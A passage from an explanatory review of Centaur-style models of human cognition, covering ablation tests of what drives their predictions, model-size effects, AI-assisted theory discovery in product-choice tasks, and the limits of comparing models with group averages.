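*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* contains the most thorough test so far, though on smaller models that its researchers trained in the same way as Centaur. They removed information step by step in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over chance survived:

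R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with the full text)

NLL is the negative log-likelihood and k is the number of options, so guessing scores ln k. With two options, a model whose NLL rises from 0.50 to 0.53 keeps (0.693 − 0.53) / (0.693 − 0.50), or 84%, of its advantage over guessing.

| What the model received | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| Instructions removed | 84% |
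| Stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −12% |
| Earlier choices, with a minimal list of options | −26% |

Removing the instructions lowered scores only slightly, which agrees with Liu and Ding. The sharp drop in the next row is strong evidence against the claim that earlier choices are enough. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* attributes the earlier result to the tasks the critics picked, since choices alone carry a lot of information in some of them. However, scores below chance mean the models were confidently wrong, which may partly reflect how unfamiliar the altered text was.

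The same researchers found that size hardly matters for predicting new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could equal their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur if they allowed the extra training to adjust more. Across eight models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, negative log-likelihood differed by only 0.028 on familiar experiments but by 0.244 on 18 new ones, where the larger models were clearly better. They therefore recommend such models for estimating noise ceilings, and only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. They don't regard them as theories of cognition, because the models don't specify a mechanism.

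### From predictions to theories

A good predictor can still help someone find a theory. For example, Binz and colleagues studied a task in which people choose between two products using experts' ratings. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to suggest a strategy, wrote it as a program, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the program missed. In those cases, people had followed the more reliable expert against the majority. After they changed the program to weigh both the majority's view and the more reliable expert's, it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did and was still simple enough to understand.

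*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea and is the nearest thing to a reply to the critics. The team included three of Centaur's developers, Jagadish, Thomas Griffiths and Eric Schulz, and one of the model's critics, Younes Strittmatter, who had worked with Namazova. They let AI agents propose theories, design experiments to distinguish between them, and rewrite whichever theory did worse. For 25 rounds, Centaur took the place of the participants in a similar product-choice task.

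According to the best resulting theory, people go through the ratings from the most reliable to the least. They tend to stop at one where the products differ a lot compared with the other ratings, and otherwise add up all the ratings, weighted by reliability. The researchers then tested the theory on ten experiments with real people. Its mean squared error for the share choosing each product was 0.021, a typical miss of about 14 percentage points. The two textbook strategies the search started from had errors of 0.110 and 0.161, or about 33 and 40 points. Theories found by running the same procedure on people had an error of 0.018, but they had an advantage because they were derived from those ten experiments.

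A theory found without any new human data predicted people's choices, even though Centaur diverges from human behaviour elsewhere. Jagadish and colleagues explain that the simulator only has to be right about the differences between the rival theories. They also chose a task that suited Centaur, because it was close to the training data and each choice was independent of the last. That independence ruled out the problem with series of choices that Namazova and colleagues found. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when experiments move away from the training data or when the surviving theories make similar predictions.

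### Different training and different people

Even a model that passed all these tests would have learned differently from a person. Shah and colleagues contrast learning to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text with human learning, which happens through interaction and with other people's help. If a model and a child improve in the same order, that shows only a correlation. To show a shared cause, researchers would have to change the training, for example by reordering the material, and predict how the order of learning would change.

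*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* cites a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues which found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, makes the model's behaviour less like people's. Most comparisons of written answers use post-trained models, so they may underestimate how well raw models would match human behaviour.

Nearly all the comparisons also measure a model against a group average, which may not describe anyone in the group. Suppose half of a group solves every symmetry puzzle and no counting puzzle, and the other half does the reverse. The group averages 50% on both kinds. A model that answers every puzzle by coin flip would also average 50% on both, but it would resemble nobody in the group. Shah and colleagues want researchers to explain differences between people instead of averaging them away. They note that giving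 a model different personas to imitate different people has had conflicting results.

In a task where some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever choice was rewarded last time, Centaur's simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two. But each person in Psych-101 appears in only one experiment, so researchers cannot tell from these data whether someone who plans ahead in one task also does so in another. To find out whether a model captures individuals, they would need the same people to complete many different tasks.
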